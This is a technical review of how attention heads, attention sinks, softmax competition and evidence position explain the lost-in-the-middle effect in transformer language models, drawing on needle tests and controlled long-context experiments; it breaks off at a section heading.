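# Recency-biased attention heads and the lost-in-the-middle effect in transformer language models

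## How attention heads read a long context, and what is claimed about them

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far, which is called its context. The context can be as long as a novel or longer. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

Many models answer correctly less often when the passage that contains the answer (the evidence) is near the middle of a long context than when it is at the start or the end. Researchers call this the lost-in-the-middle effect, after the 2023 paper in which Nelson Liu and colleagues first reported it. For these models, a plot of accuracy against the depth of the evidence, from 0 percent at the start of the context to 100 percent at the end, looks like a U. Better use of the start is called primacy, and better use of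 the end is called recency. Psychologists use the same terms to describe how people recall lists, a parallel that *Lost in the Middle* (2025) draws explicitly.

Transformers move information from earlier words to later ones through units called attention heads. Many of these heads attend mostly to nearby text, regardless of its content, and are called recency-biased heads, or local heads. They might explain the lost-in-the-middle effect, because if much of the model uses only nearby text, the middle of a long document may go unused. Whether this explanation works depends on the mechanics of attention, since the claim that "local heads take attention away from the middle" has several possible meanings, and one of them describes something that cannot happen.

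### From tokens to attention weights

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

For every token, a head computes three shorter vectors, using matrices that training has fixed. The query encodes what sort of content would be useful at the current position. The key encodes what a token has to match against, and the value holds what the head will copy if it reads that token. The head multiplies the current query with the key of each token and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, which gives each token a score *s*. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

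$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weight of token *j* is between 0 and 1, and a head's weights at each position sum to 1. The head's output is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its token's weight.

A causal mask prevents each token in a language model from attending to later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implement it by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. If a question comes at the end of a long document, the document's tokens therefore cannot attend to it. Only the tokens of the question and the answer can use the question to find evidence in the document. Evidence at the end of the document (100 percent depth) is closest to those tokens, and evidence at the start (0 percent depth) is farthest from them.

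The original transformer had eight attention heads in each layer. Mistral-7B, an open model whose internals researchers often study, has 1,024 in total. Each head has its own matrices and therefore its own attention pattern. Attention scores can depend on the distance between tokens as well as their content, because the model also encodes position. The most common method is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys according to their tokens' positions.

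### How tokens compete inside one head

Because the weights must sum to 1, a token can gain weight only if other tokens lose it. Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 5, and 1,000 other tokens have a score of 0. The evidence contributes *e*⁵, about 148, to the sum in the formula, and the others contribute 1 each, so the evidence has a weight of 148 / 1,148, or about 0.13. If the nearest 100 of those tokens gain 2 points for being near, each contributes about 7.4 instead of 1, and the sum rises to about 1,787. The weight of the evidence then falls to about 0.08, even though the evidence and its match with the question are unchanged.

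The size of this loss depends heavily on how well the evidence matched to begin with:

| Score of the evidence | Other tokens | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 with score 0 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 900 with score 0, nearest 100 with score 2 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 10,000 with score 0 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 1,000 with score 0 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 900 with score 0, nearest 100 with score 2 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1,000 with score 0, one rival with score 10 | 0.49 |

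When a head matches the evidence strongly, the bonus for nearness barely changes the evidence's weight, but a single competing token that matches equally well halves it. Liu (2026) makes the same point from the same formula in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, noting that a thousand dissimilar tokens add little to the sum, while a handful of near-copies of the evidence can halve its share.

A longer context can also dilute attention. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed limits, every weight must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of tokens *n* grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that to keep its share of attention, the evidence needs a score lead over the other tokens that grows with the logarithm of the length. In the example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 other tokens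 requires a score of about 7.3 instead of 5. This dilution is a plausible explanation for why models do worse on longer inputs, but it doesn't explain why they do worse when the evidence is in the middle, because at a fixed length it lowers the evidence's weight by the same amount at every position.

The nearness bonus also occurs in real models. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) reports that, in the open models Llama and GPT-J, removing the effect of position from each head lowered the attention scores of near tokens and raised those of far ones.

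Attention sinks complicate every measurement of where heads read. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a great deal of weight while carrying little content. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful, and in practice much of that weight goes to a sink. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and attributed it to this constraint and to the first tokens being visible from every later position. When they let the model Llama-2-13B keep only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

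*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token, a sink, has unusually small value vectors, so even a large weight on it adds little to the head's output. Heavy attention to the start of a context is therefore poor evidence that the model is using the text there. Sinks also make it harder to define a local head. A head with 60 percent of its weight on the sink, 30 percent on nearby tokens and 10 percent on distant ones would be 30 percent local if the sink is counted and 75 percent local if it is not. This difference matters in practice, since Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all the heads of Mistral-7B and found 60 percent of the raw weight on sinks, defined broadly to include line breaks and the first 64 positions.

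### Layers and the residual stream

A head's effect depends on both what it reads and what it writes. For each token the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream, which starts as the token's initial vector. Every head and every feed-forward network adds its output to that sum, and later layers take the sum as their input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

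Since the final stream is a sum, an answer's logit splits exactly into one contribution per component. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this split to identify which heads write the answer. In a Qwen model, fourteen heads accounted for half of the change in the logit when the correct answer changed. The heads that retrieved the information from the context contributed little to the logit directly. They passed the information to heads in later layers, which made most of the direct contribution. Measuring direct contributions therefore identifies the last head in a chain and can miss the head that retrieved the information.

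Such chains can also bring distant content within a local head's reach. A token can take in information from a neighbour in one layer, and a later token can take it from that token in the next. With a reach of 64 tokens per layer, content can travel about 2,000 tokens over 32 layers. That is far too short for a long document, so a model also needs some heads that attend directly to distant tokens. Within that range, this relay can work surprisingly well. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), a study of video transformers, compared the half of the heads with the shortest reach against the half with the longest. The long-reach half carried disturbances further in early layers, but the short-reach half gradually overtook it with depth. A video frame has far more local structure than a page of text, so the result may not transfer fully, but it is a reason not to treat a head's reach as the model's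 reach.

Heads that attend to distant tokens can depend on local heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, however far back that is. This requires each token's representation to include information about the token before it, which a head in an earlier layer provides by attending exactly one token back. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

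### Two routes by which local reading could hold distant content back

**Competition inside a head.** As in the softmax example, a head that could read the evidence gives part of its weight to tokens just because they are near, and so copies less of the evidence. Each head's weights sum to 1 separately, so a local head cannot take weight from another head in the same layer. Even if 900 of a model's 1,024 heads read only the last few tokens, a retrieval head, one that reads the relevant passage from far back when the model needs it, could still place all of its weight on the evidence. A plot of attention averaged over all heads would not show this.

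**Competition between heads.** The evidence can reach the residual stream but be outweighed by other outputs. For example, if retrieval heads add 3 points to the logit of the right answer and heads that read nearby text add 4 points to a wrong one, the model will give the wrong answer even though its retrieval heads read perfectly. Halving the output of the heads that read nearby text would put the right answer ahead by 1 point.

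*SEAL* (Lee, Seok and colleagues, 2025) describes a case like this. The model LongChat-7B had to find the number 24819 in a long list, but it wrote 24856. At the fourth digit, where the two numbers first differ, some heads raised the logit of the wrong digit, 5, more than others raised that of the correct digit, 1. The 1 still had a visible peak, so the model had retrieved the right information. Adjusting the strength of individual heads was enough to correct the answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that training data give models a preference for local text. However, they chose which heads to adjust by the effect on accuracy, not by where the heads read, so the example shows that heads compete but not that the losing heads read distant text and the winning heads read local text.

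The two routes can also interact. What a head adds to the stream in one layer changes the queries that later layers compute from it. A local head in layer 5 could distort the query that a retrieval head in layer 15 uses to find the evidence, which would lower the weight the retrieval head gives to that evidence. Someone who looked only at the retrieval head would see competition inside that head and miss its origin in layer 5.

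### Ablation

Researchers study what a head contributes by removing it and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. The crudest version sets the head's output to zero, which can push the model into a state that never occurred in training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors the gentler methods of replacing the output with its average over many texts or with the output from a different text. Both keep what the head always adds and remove only what varies with the input. Researchers can also scale a head's output down by, for example, 10 percent, which is closer to the idea of suppression.

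Ablation is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads, which removed part of every head instead of all of one. On the small model GPT-2, the effects this code gave for the 144 heads barely correlated (0.057) with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

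Even when an ablation is done correctly, other components often seem to compensate for the lost head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) warns that the measured effect can then differ greatly from what the head was contributing. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that anything is being repaired. They argue that the compensating components were counteracting the head all along, and that removing it only reveals this. The dispute matters here because suppression by local heads would look like this kind of constant opposition between components.

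### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Writers on this subject make three claims, each stronger than the last. They often move from one to the next without new evidence, but evidence for a weaker claim does not by itself support a stronger one.

Researchers can settle whether local heads exist by recording attention weights over many texts, provided they define "near" and state how they handle attention sinks. *RecurFormer* (2024) scores each head by how concentrated its weight is on recent tokens, and had to adjust the score because some heads put so much weight on the first token. Still, "local head" may be a label for one end of a range. According to Oskin, almost every head in Mistral-7B does several kinds of reading at once, and the typical head spends less than a quarter of its non-sink weight on its main one.

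Observation alone cannot show that local heads hold distant content back, because a head that reads nearby text may be harmless to distant evidence or, like the head that reads one token back, necessary for finding it. Testing the claim requires an intervention. If the claim is true, weakening the local heads, or removing their bonus for nearby tokens, should improve the model's use of distant evidence more than weakening randomly chosen heads from the same layers does. Huang recommends such matched controls, along with new prompts that were not used to choose the heads and a graded measure such as the probability of the right answer, since accuracy misses changes too small to flip a response. A drop in performance after removing local heads would not refute the claim outright, because the same head may supply something the model needs while suppressing something else.

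Testing the claim that local heads cause the loss in the middle requires an intervention at several evidence depths, with context length held fixed. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly with the evidence at the start, 50 percent with it in the middle and 80 percent with it at the end. If weakening local heads changes these scores to 90, 60 and 90, the heads were hindering the use of evidence at all three depths, but the dip is still 30 points. If the scores become 80, 75 and 80, the heads were responsible for most of the dip. An average over depths cannot distinguish these two cases.

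### Why recency alone does not give a U-shape

The third claim has a more basic problem. When the question comes at the end, the start of the context is further from it than the middle is. Any preference for nearby tokens that weakens with distance should therefore make the start the worst place for relevant information.

If a head's scores fall by half a point for every 1,000 tokens of distance, then in a 10,000-token context, evidence in the middle contributes 0.08 times as much to the softmax sum as the same evidence at the very end. Evidence at the start contributes 0.007 times as much, a twelfth of the contribution from the middle. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove more generally that a fixed penalty per token of distance makes weights within a single layer fall off exponentially. If instead only the nearest 100 tokens gain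 2 points, the weight on evidence drops from 0.13 to 0.08 both at the start and in the middle. These biases therefore predict accuracy that rises towards the end of the context, or stays flat and then rises, but not the higher accuracy at the start that is part of the lost-in-the-middle effect.

A U-shape therefore also requires a source of primacy. One candidate is the causal mask, which gives early tokens more paths to influence the final position in a stack of layers. Wu and colleagues show that this can outweigh the penalty for distance. Training data may also matter. In their small models, the U appeared when the training answers were at the first or last position, but not when they were spread evenly. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) derives U-shaped profiles from the combined effect of the mask, the positional encoding and the residual stream.

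The local heads could still be part of the cause, because accuracy does not change linearly with attention weight. In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liu found that performance barely suffered until the weight on the evidence fell to about 0.35, and then deteriorated steeply. Suppose primacy gives evidence at the start a weight of 0.60 and evidence in the middle 0.40, both above that threshold. If the local heads' bonus for the nearest 100 tokens is added, the weights fall to about 0.48 and 0.29, and only the middle is below it. Weakening the local heads would then restore accuracy in the middle and leave it unchanged at the start, even though those heads had affected both positions equally and the difference between the two came from primacy.

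## Tests that move the answer through the context

Researchers measure the lost-in-the-middle effect by moving the evidence to different positions in the context while keeping the question and the rest of the context the same. Nelson Liu and colleagues established this method in their 2023 paper, *Lost in the Middle*, which tested models on answering a question from a set of documents and looking up an entry in a long list.

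### The original experiments

The document task used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and annotators had answered from Wikipedia. Each context held 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, followed by the question. One passage contained the answer. The rest were distractors, which a search system chose as the most relevant passages that did not contain the answer. Twenty passages came to about 3,000 tokens. A response counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it.

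Nelson Liu and colleagues also gave each model the questions with no documents, which tests its memory, and with only the document that contains the answer, which tests whether it can read the answer without other documents present. The table compares accuracy, in percent, in these two conditions with accuracy when the model gets 20 documents.

| Model | No documents | Answer in 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Only the right document |
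|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the clearest U-shaped accuracy curve. Its accuracy fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first document to the tenth, where it was slightly lower than with no documents. The prompt included an instruction to use only the search results, which may have made the model less likely to answer from memory.

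The other models fit the description less well. Scores for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than 5 points across positions. LongChat-13B did no better when the right document was last than when it was tenth, so it showed primacy with almost no recency. Adding other documents lowered Claude-1.3's score far more than moving the right one did, since even with the right document in the best position, it scored 16 points lower than with that document alone.

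"Middle" is also a loose term for where GPT-3.5-Turbo failed. As the answer moved away from the start, the model lost 22 percentage points of accuracy, almost 19 of them by the fifth document, about 600 tokens into the context. Accuracy was unusually high at the very start, then roughly equally low at most positions until the last document. This pattern was stronger with 30 documents than with 10. In the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger context window (the most tokens a model accepts), going from 10 documents to 30 lowered accuracy at the start from 76.9 to 73.4 percent and the lowest accuracy in between from 61.0 to 50.5. Accuracy at the end rose slightly, from 62.5 to 63.7.

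Several checks rule out simple artefacts as the cause of the U-shaped accuracy curve. The distractors normally appeared in order of relevance, so a model might have learned to favour the first search result. When Nelson Liu and colleagues shuffled them and said so in the prompt, accuracy fell slightly at the start and rose slightly elsewhere, but the U shape remained. It also remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, which made the task easier, and when they removed questions with more than one defensible answer. They also tested GPT-4 on 500 questions, and it scored higher overall, but its accuracy was still U-shaped.

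The second task tests little besides lookup. The context is a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model has to return the partner of a given identifier. This is close to what an induction head does. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the right pair was in the middle, and with 300 pairs the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger context window fell to 45.6 percent accuracy at its worst position. With 140 pairs, LongChat-13B tended to write code for looking up the answer instead of giving it when the right pair was at the start.

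### What changes when the question comes first

In both tasks the question came last, so the causal mask kept the earlier tokens from attending to it. Nelson Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the material. On the lookup task this nearly eliminated errors, and the larger-window GPT-3.5-Turbo got everything right with 300 pairs. On the document task it barely changed the curve. Accuracy rose slightly when the answer was at the start and fell slightly when it was elsewhere.

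So models may fail the two tasks for different reasons. In the lookup task, giving the model the target in advance was enough to fix the problem, which suggests that it could process the middle of the context but had trouble searching it afterwards. The document task must involve a further difficulty, perhaps judging which of several plausible passages answers the question.

"Lost in the Middle" also tested two encoder-decoder models, whose input tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens. The accuracy of one, Flan-UL2, varied by only 1.9 percentage points across positions on inputs within the 2,048 tokens it had seen in training. On longer inputs, its accuracy also formed a U-shaped curve. The first result fits the idea that the causal mask helps produce the effect, but the U-shaped curve on longer inputs means that the mask cannot be the only cause.

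The shape of the curve also depended on model size. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models showed only a recency effect, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions showed the full U, with a primacy effect as well. A preference for nearby text would be enough to produce the smaller models' curve, but not the larger models' primacy effect. The base version of MPT-30B had a U before it was trained to follow instructions, so that training was not the source of the primacy effect. The gap between the base model's best and worst positions was nearly 10 points, compared with about 4 for the instruction-trained version.

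### How full the window is

Later studies disagreed about whether the effect was general. Tests on inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens usually found it, while a benchmark with inputs of around 100,000 tokens did not. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, argue that measuring input length as a share of each model's context window removes much of the disagreement.

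The tests covered six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, using inputs that filled 6 to 100 percent of each window. Each input placed a short invented story at the start, in the middle or at the end of irrelevant text, and the model answered two yes-or-no questions about the story. For example, a story might say that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question might ask whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states. The reasoning question might ask whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the text only implies.

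One measure of the middle loss is how far accuracy in the middle falls below accuracy at the start, plus how far it falls below accuracy at the end. Accuracies of 90 percent at the start, 70 percent in the middle and 80 percent at the end would score 20 + 10 = 30 points. If accuracy at either end is no higher than in the middle, the score is zero because the accuracy curve is not U-shaped.

By this measure the loss was largest when the input filled up to half of the window. Beyond that it shrank quickly, because the start became worse and not because the middle became easier to use. The advantage of the end grew until the window was half full and then held steady, while the advantage of the start collapsed and, in the retrieval questions, became a disadvantage. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the relevant information was at the end, next best in the middle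 and worst at the start, as recency alone predicts.

*HELMET* (2024), a benchmark that places evidence at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best when the evidence was near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start.

Veseli and colleagues suggest that models train mostly on short texts and learn from them to prefer the start of the context. The original experiments are evidence against the advertised context limit as the cause, so the length of the training texts is a more plausible explanation.

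Twenty documents filled about 72 percent of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window and 18 percent of the window in the version with a larger one, yet the two models' accuracies differed by at most 0.3 points at every position. So although the share of the window filled is useful for comparing different models, it may be a proxy for something else, such as how much training a model had at each length.

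The paired questions also show that most of the loss in reasoning came from failing to find the passage. When a model answered the retrieval question correctly, it answered the matching reasoning question correctly 72 to 82 percent of the time, and for some models that rate hardly depended on the passage's position. When retrieval failed, the rate was 35 to 52 percent, about what guessing would give, and it dipped markedly when the passage was in the middle of the context.

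### Practical document retrieval

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's context. Nelson Liu and colleagues suggested that such systems might do better by moving relevant passages towards the start. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that such reordering strategies did no better than shuffling the passages at random.

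Their explanation is that good search systems also retrieve passages that mislead the model. For more than 60 percent of queries, the top ten results included at least one highly distracting passage. A favourable position makes the model more likely to use a passage, which helps misleading passages as much as correct ones. The model's bias can therefore be as strong as in a controlled test and still make little difference to the average score.

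The wording and layout of the prompt can matter as much. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) reran the ten-document task on 200 questions with a small transformer. With one prompt template, the model scored 7 points higher when the answer was at the start of the context than when it was in the middle. With a different template, the gap was 0.5 points, although the model and its attention heads were the same.

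### Needle tests

The most common test of this type hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text. In the original version, which *Nevermind* (2024) describes, the text consists of essays by the programmer Paul Graham, and the needle names eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. The model then has to name the best thing to do in San Francisco. Repeating the test with the needle at many depths and the text at many lengths gives a grid of scores.

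The tester controls the needle's depth exactly, but the task is easy. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that a needle unrelated to its surroundings is easier to retrieve. The question also repeats the needle's words, so an attention head can find the needle by matching strings. A harder benchmark, NoLiMa, removes that shortcut. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. Harder matching does not always produce a U-shaped accuracy curve, though. According to Veseli and colleagues, the NoLiMa researchers saw accuracy drop in the middle at only one of the many lengths they tested.

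Tests with several needles are easy to get wrong. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model found all four needles 25 percent of the time, but all eight 85 percent of the time. The placement program had put more of the eight near the end of the context, so the researchers discarded the result and fixed the positions.

Many widely cited results concern the length of the input rather than the depth of the answer within it. Hong, Troynikov and Huber, in *Context Rot*, tested 18 models and found them less reliable as inputs grew. In *Needle Threading* (2024), several models fell below 20 percent accuracy on multi-needle retrieval as they approached their context limits, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did equally well whether the needles were clustered or scattered. An overall score that falls with length is not evidence of a lost-in-the-middle effect, because accuracy may have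 fallen equally at every depth.

### Recent models on single facts

For simple lookup, the strongest recent models show little or no middle loss. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on transcripts of the TV series *Friends*. He inserted 20 invented snippets of dialogue, such as Joey signing up for banjo lessons, at even intervals and asked 26 questions about them. With extended reasoning switched off, the model answered all 26 correctly at each of seven lengths, from 13 to 92 percent of its roughly million-token window.

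The facts were unique, nothing in the transcript competed with them, and the questions were direct. A perfect score also makes it impossible to tell whether some positions were harder than others. Still, a model with GPT-3.5-Turbo's weakness would have failed this test, as would a model that could not recall the start of its context when the input was near the length limit.

Other models' accuracy varies more with the answer's position. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into Balzac's novels at ten depths and ten context lengths. Averaged over lengths, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 were almost perfect at every depth when they only had to repeat a fact, but GPT-5-mini dropped to about 80 percent at the midpoint. Vendors' statements can be more favourable than outside tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions found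 a needle at every position in contexts of up to a million tokens, but *TimeStampEval* (2025) found that the same models did not retrieve one consistently across formats and questions.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the original experiment with modern models. It used 20 documents, the same five positions and 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, accuracy varied across positions by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. The small Qwen3-1.7B varied by 6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish. Most of the models still had a shallow U-shaped accuracy curve. DeepSeek's models had flatter curves when allowed to reason at length before answering.

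The comparison with 2023 somewhat exaggerates the progress. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random, which makes the right document easier to spot. Newer models may also have learned more of the answers in training, and the document's position doesn't affect answers recalled from training. For a single model, a two-point spread over 500 questions could be chance, but most of the models show the same shape, which is better evidence that a small effect remains.

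### Recent models on harder tasks

Some models still show large position effects when the task requires more than lookup. In the Balzac test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the deepest U-shaped accuracy curve. Its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50 percent when the answer was in the middle of the context, then recovered as the answer moved towards the end.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through a full context window. GPT-5-mini retrieved all ten when most of them were near the two ends and none when they were concentrated around the middle. They gave only one quiz per arrangement, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20 percent or less on inference even with the facts near the ends. The lost-in-the-middle effect cannot explain that result, so combining scattered facts appears to be a separate difficulty.

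In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the whole task instead of a fact. They placed a school maths problem either at the end of the context or in the middle, surrounded by other maths problems. The table gives percent accuracy for four 2026 models, with 50 problems per condition.

| Model | 64,000 tokens of solved problems: end | Middle | 8,000 tokens of unsolved problems: end | Middle |
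|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |

Three of the four models were unaffected by position in the long context of solved problems, but all four did much worse when the target problem was in the middle of the far shorter context of unsolved ones. Distance therefore cannot explain the drop. When the context is full of unsolved problems, a model may answer the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues tested five older models and found that 76 percent of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target was in the middle, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. They did not test the start, so their results cannot distinguish a U-shaped effect from plain recency.

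Developers publish little that would settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context benchmarks, including needle tests, in the main results tables for these four models and found none. The tables featured coding and agent tasks, which do not control where the relevant information appears in the context.

### Why accuracy curves cannot identify the heads responsible

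Models without attention heads can also be more accurate when the answer is at the end of the context than in the middle. State-space models, which have no attention, process a text one token at a time and store what they have read in a fixed-size state that they update as they go. Behera and colleagues compared two of them with a transformer of similar size trained on the same texts, using 800 questions with ten documents each. All three models did better with the answer at the end than in the middle, the transformer by 7.5 points and the state-space models by 7.7 and 10.5. Only the transformer also did better with the answer at the start than in the middle, by 5.2 points.

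Local heads may still cause the recency effect in transformers, but the effect itself is not evidence that they do. If anything, the comparison links attention to primacy, though only tentatively, because the models also differed in depth and in how they encode position. In a closer comparison, a state-space model with some attention layers added had a primacy advantage 1.9 points larger than that of a pure state-space model, a difference that could be due to chance.

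Models with different attention patterns can also behave similarly. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from long lists of candidates mostly favoured early ones, although their attention patterns varied substantially. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that benchmark scores do not measure where attention went, so they cannot be used to distinguish failures due to attention sinks from failures due to recency.

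Some errors on facts in the middle of the context may occur because the model finds the evidence but declines to answer. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told GPT-5-mini to admit when an answer was not in the text, its accuracy at full length on facts that were in the text fell from 89 to 72 percent, and errors clustered at middle and late depths. Correct answers are also ambiguous, since the model may not have located all the evidence. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) asked models to cite the lines behind each answer and found that the citations were often incomplete when an answer depended on two needles.

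Training can change the curve without changing the architecture. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that further training of Mistral-7B on questions whose answers could be anywhere in a long context greatly reduced its drop in accuracy on answers in the middle. The training might have flattened the curve by making local heads less local, strengthening the retrieval heads, or teaching later layers to make better use of a weak signal.

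A flat accuracy curve doesn't show that attention is even. A head could give evidence a weight of 0.90 at the end of the context and only 0.45 in the middle. Both weights are above the threshold Liu found in a small model, so such a model would answer correctly in both cases.

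## Tests that separate position from length and competing text

A longer context has more tokens than a shorter one, usually contains more text that could pass for the answer, and often places the evidence farther from the question. Any of these could make a model fail, so a failure on a long context may not be due to position. How much a bad position hurts performance may also depend on the surrounding text, as the maths tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest.

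### One fact in four contexts

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (not the Nelson Liu of the original lost-in-the-middle paper) tried to separate the effect of length from that of competing text. For each test, Liu placed a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth in the context and asked for the river's code at the end. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using four versions of every context. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with random numbers as the neutral and hidden filler. Loss is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the correct code's probability fell relative to the short version, so a loss of 4.76 means the code became about 117 times less likely.

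| Version | Text around the evidence | Median loss at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Short | None | 0 by definition |
| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence | 0.004 |
| Competing | Statements in the same form as the evidence | 4.76 |
| Masked | Filler that no later token can attend to, with all positions unchanged | 1.20 |

With neutral filler, this model's accuracy stayed between 96 and 100 percent from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 11 to 21 percent with competing statements. Three of the other models were also nearly perfect with neutral filler, though only up to 4,000 tokens, and OLMo-2-1B fell to 91 percent at 2,048. Because the depth was random, these scores allow only a small lost-in-the-middle effect. Even if every error at 96 percent accuracy fell in the middle third of the context, accuracy there would still be 88 percent.

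Each competing statement names a noun drawn at random from a list of 51, so some give the river a different code. A context of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent when there was no contradiction and 25 to 52 percent when there was at least one. Statements that shared only the form of the evidence barely reduced accuracy at these lengths. Every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so Liu could not measure their effect in longer contexts.

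The contradictions also make the fall in accuracy less surprising. Nothing in the context marks 4821 as the river's true code, so no reader could reliably pick it. A model that divided its probability evenly among 51 codes would have a loss of about 3.9, which is most of the 4.76 that Liu measured. The models did worse than an even split. With one contradiction in 2,048 tokens, an even split would give a loss of 0.69, but Qwen2.5-1.5B had a loss of 1.37. Even so, much of the loss comes from asking a question that has no single answer, rather than from a failure to retrieve a fact the model could have identified.

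### Attention on the evidence as a predictor

Liu also measured how much attention the evidence kept in the eight heads that gave it the most weight in the short context, chosen separately for each model and setting. The measure is the attention weight from the question's final token to the evidence, summed over the evidence's tokens and averaged over the eight heads. Across models, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.77 in the short context and from 0.17 to 0.31 among competing statements.

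Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this measure's inverse explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8 percent. For two models, Liu also analysed contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, where attention still explained about a third of the variance and length 2 to 3 percent. Adding the number of contradictions as a predictor raised the explained variance by at most 4 percentage points. This fits the idea that contradictions do harm by drawing attention away from the evidence.

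These percentages depend partly on what the experiment varied. The main analysis covers only a fourfold range of lengths and mixes contexts with and without contradictions. In the contexts without contradictions, where losses were small, attention explained 2 to 10 percent of the variance. Liu did not alter attention to see whether the loss changed, so weak attention could be a symptom of a problem elsewhere, such as in an earlier layer that helps form the query.

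The measure also does not show where the lost weight went. It could have gone to the contradictions, to tokens near the question, or to the attention sink, which Liu did not exclude. Because Liu chose the eight heads because they attend to the evidence, they resemble retrieval heads more than local ones.

### Losses when the filler is hidden

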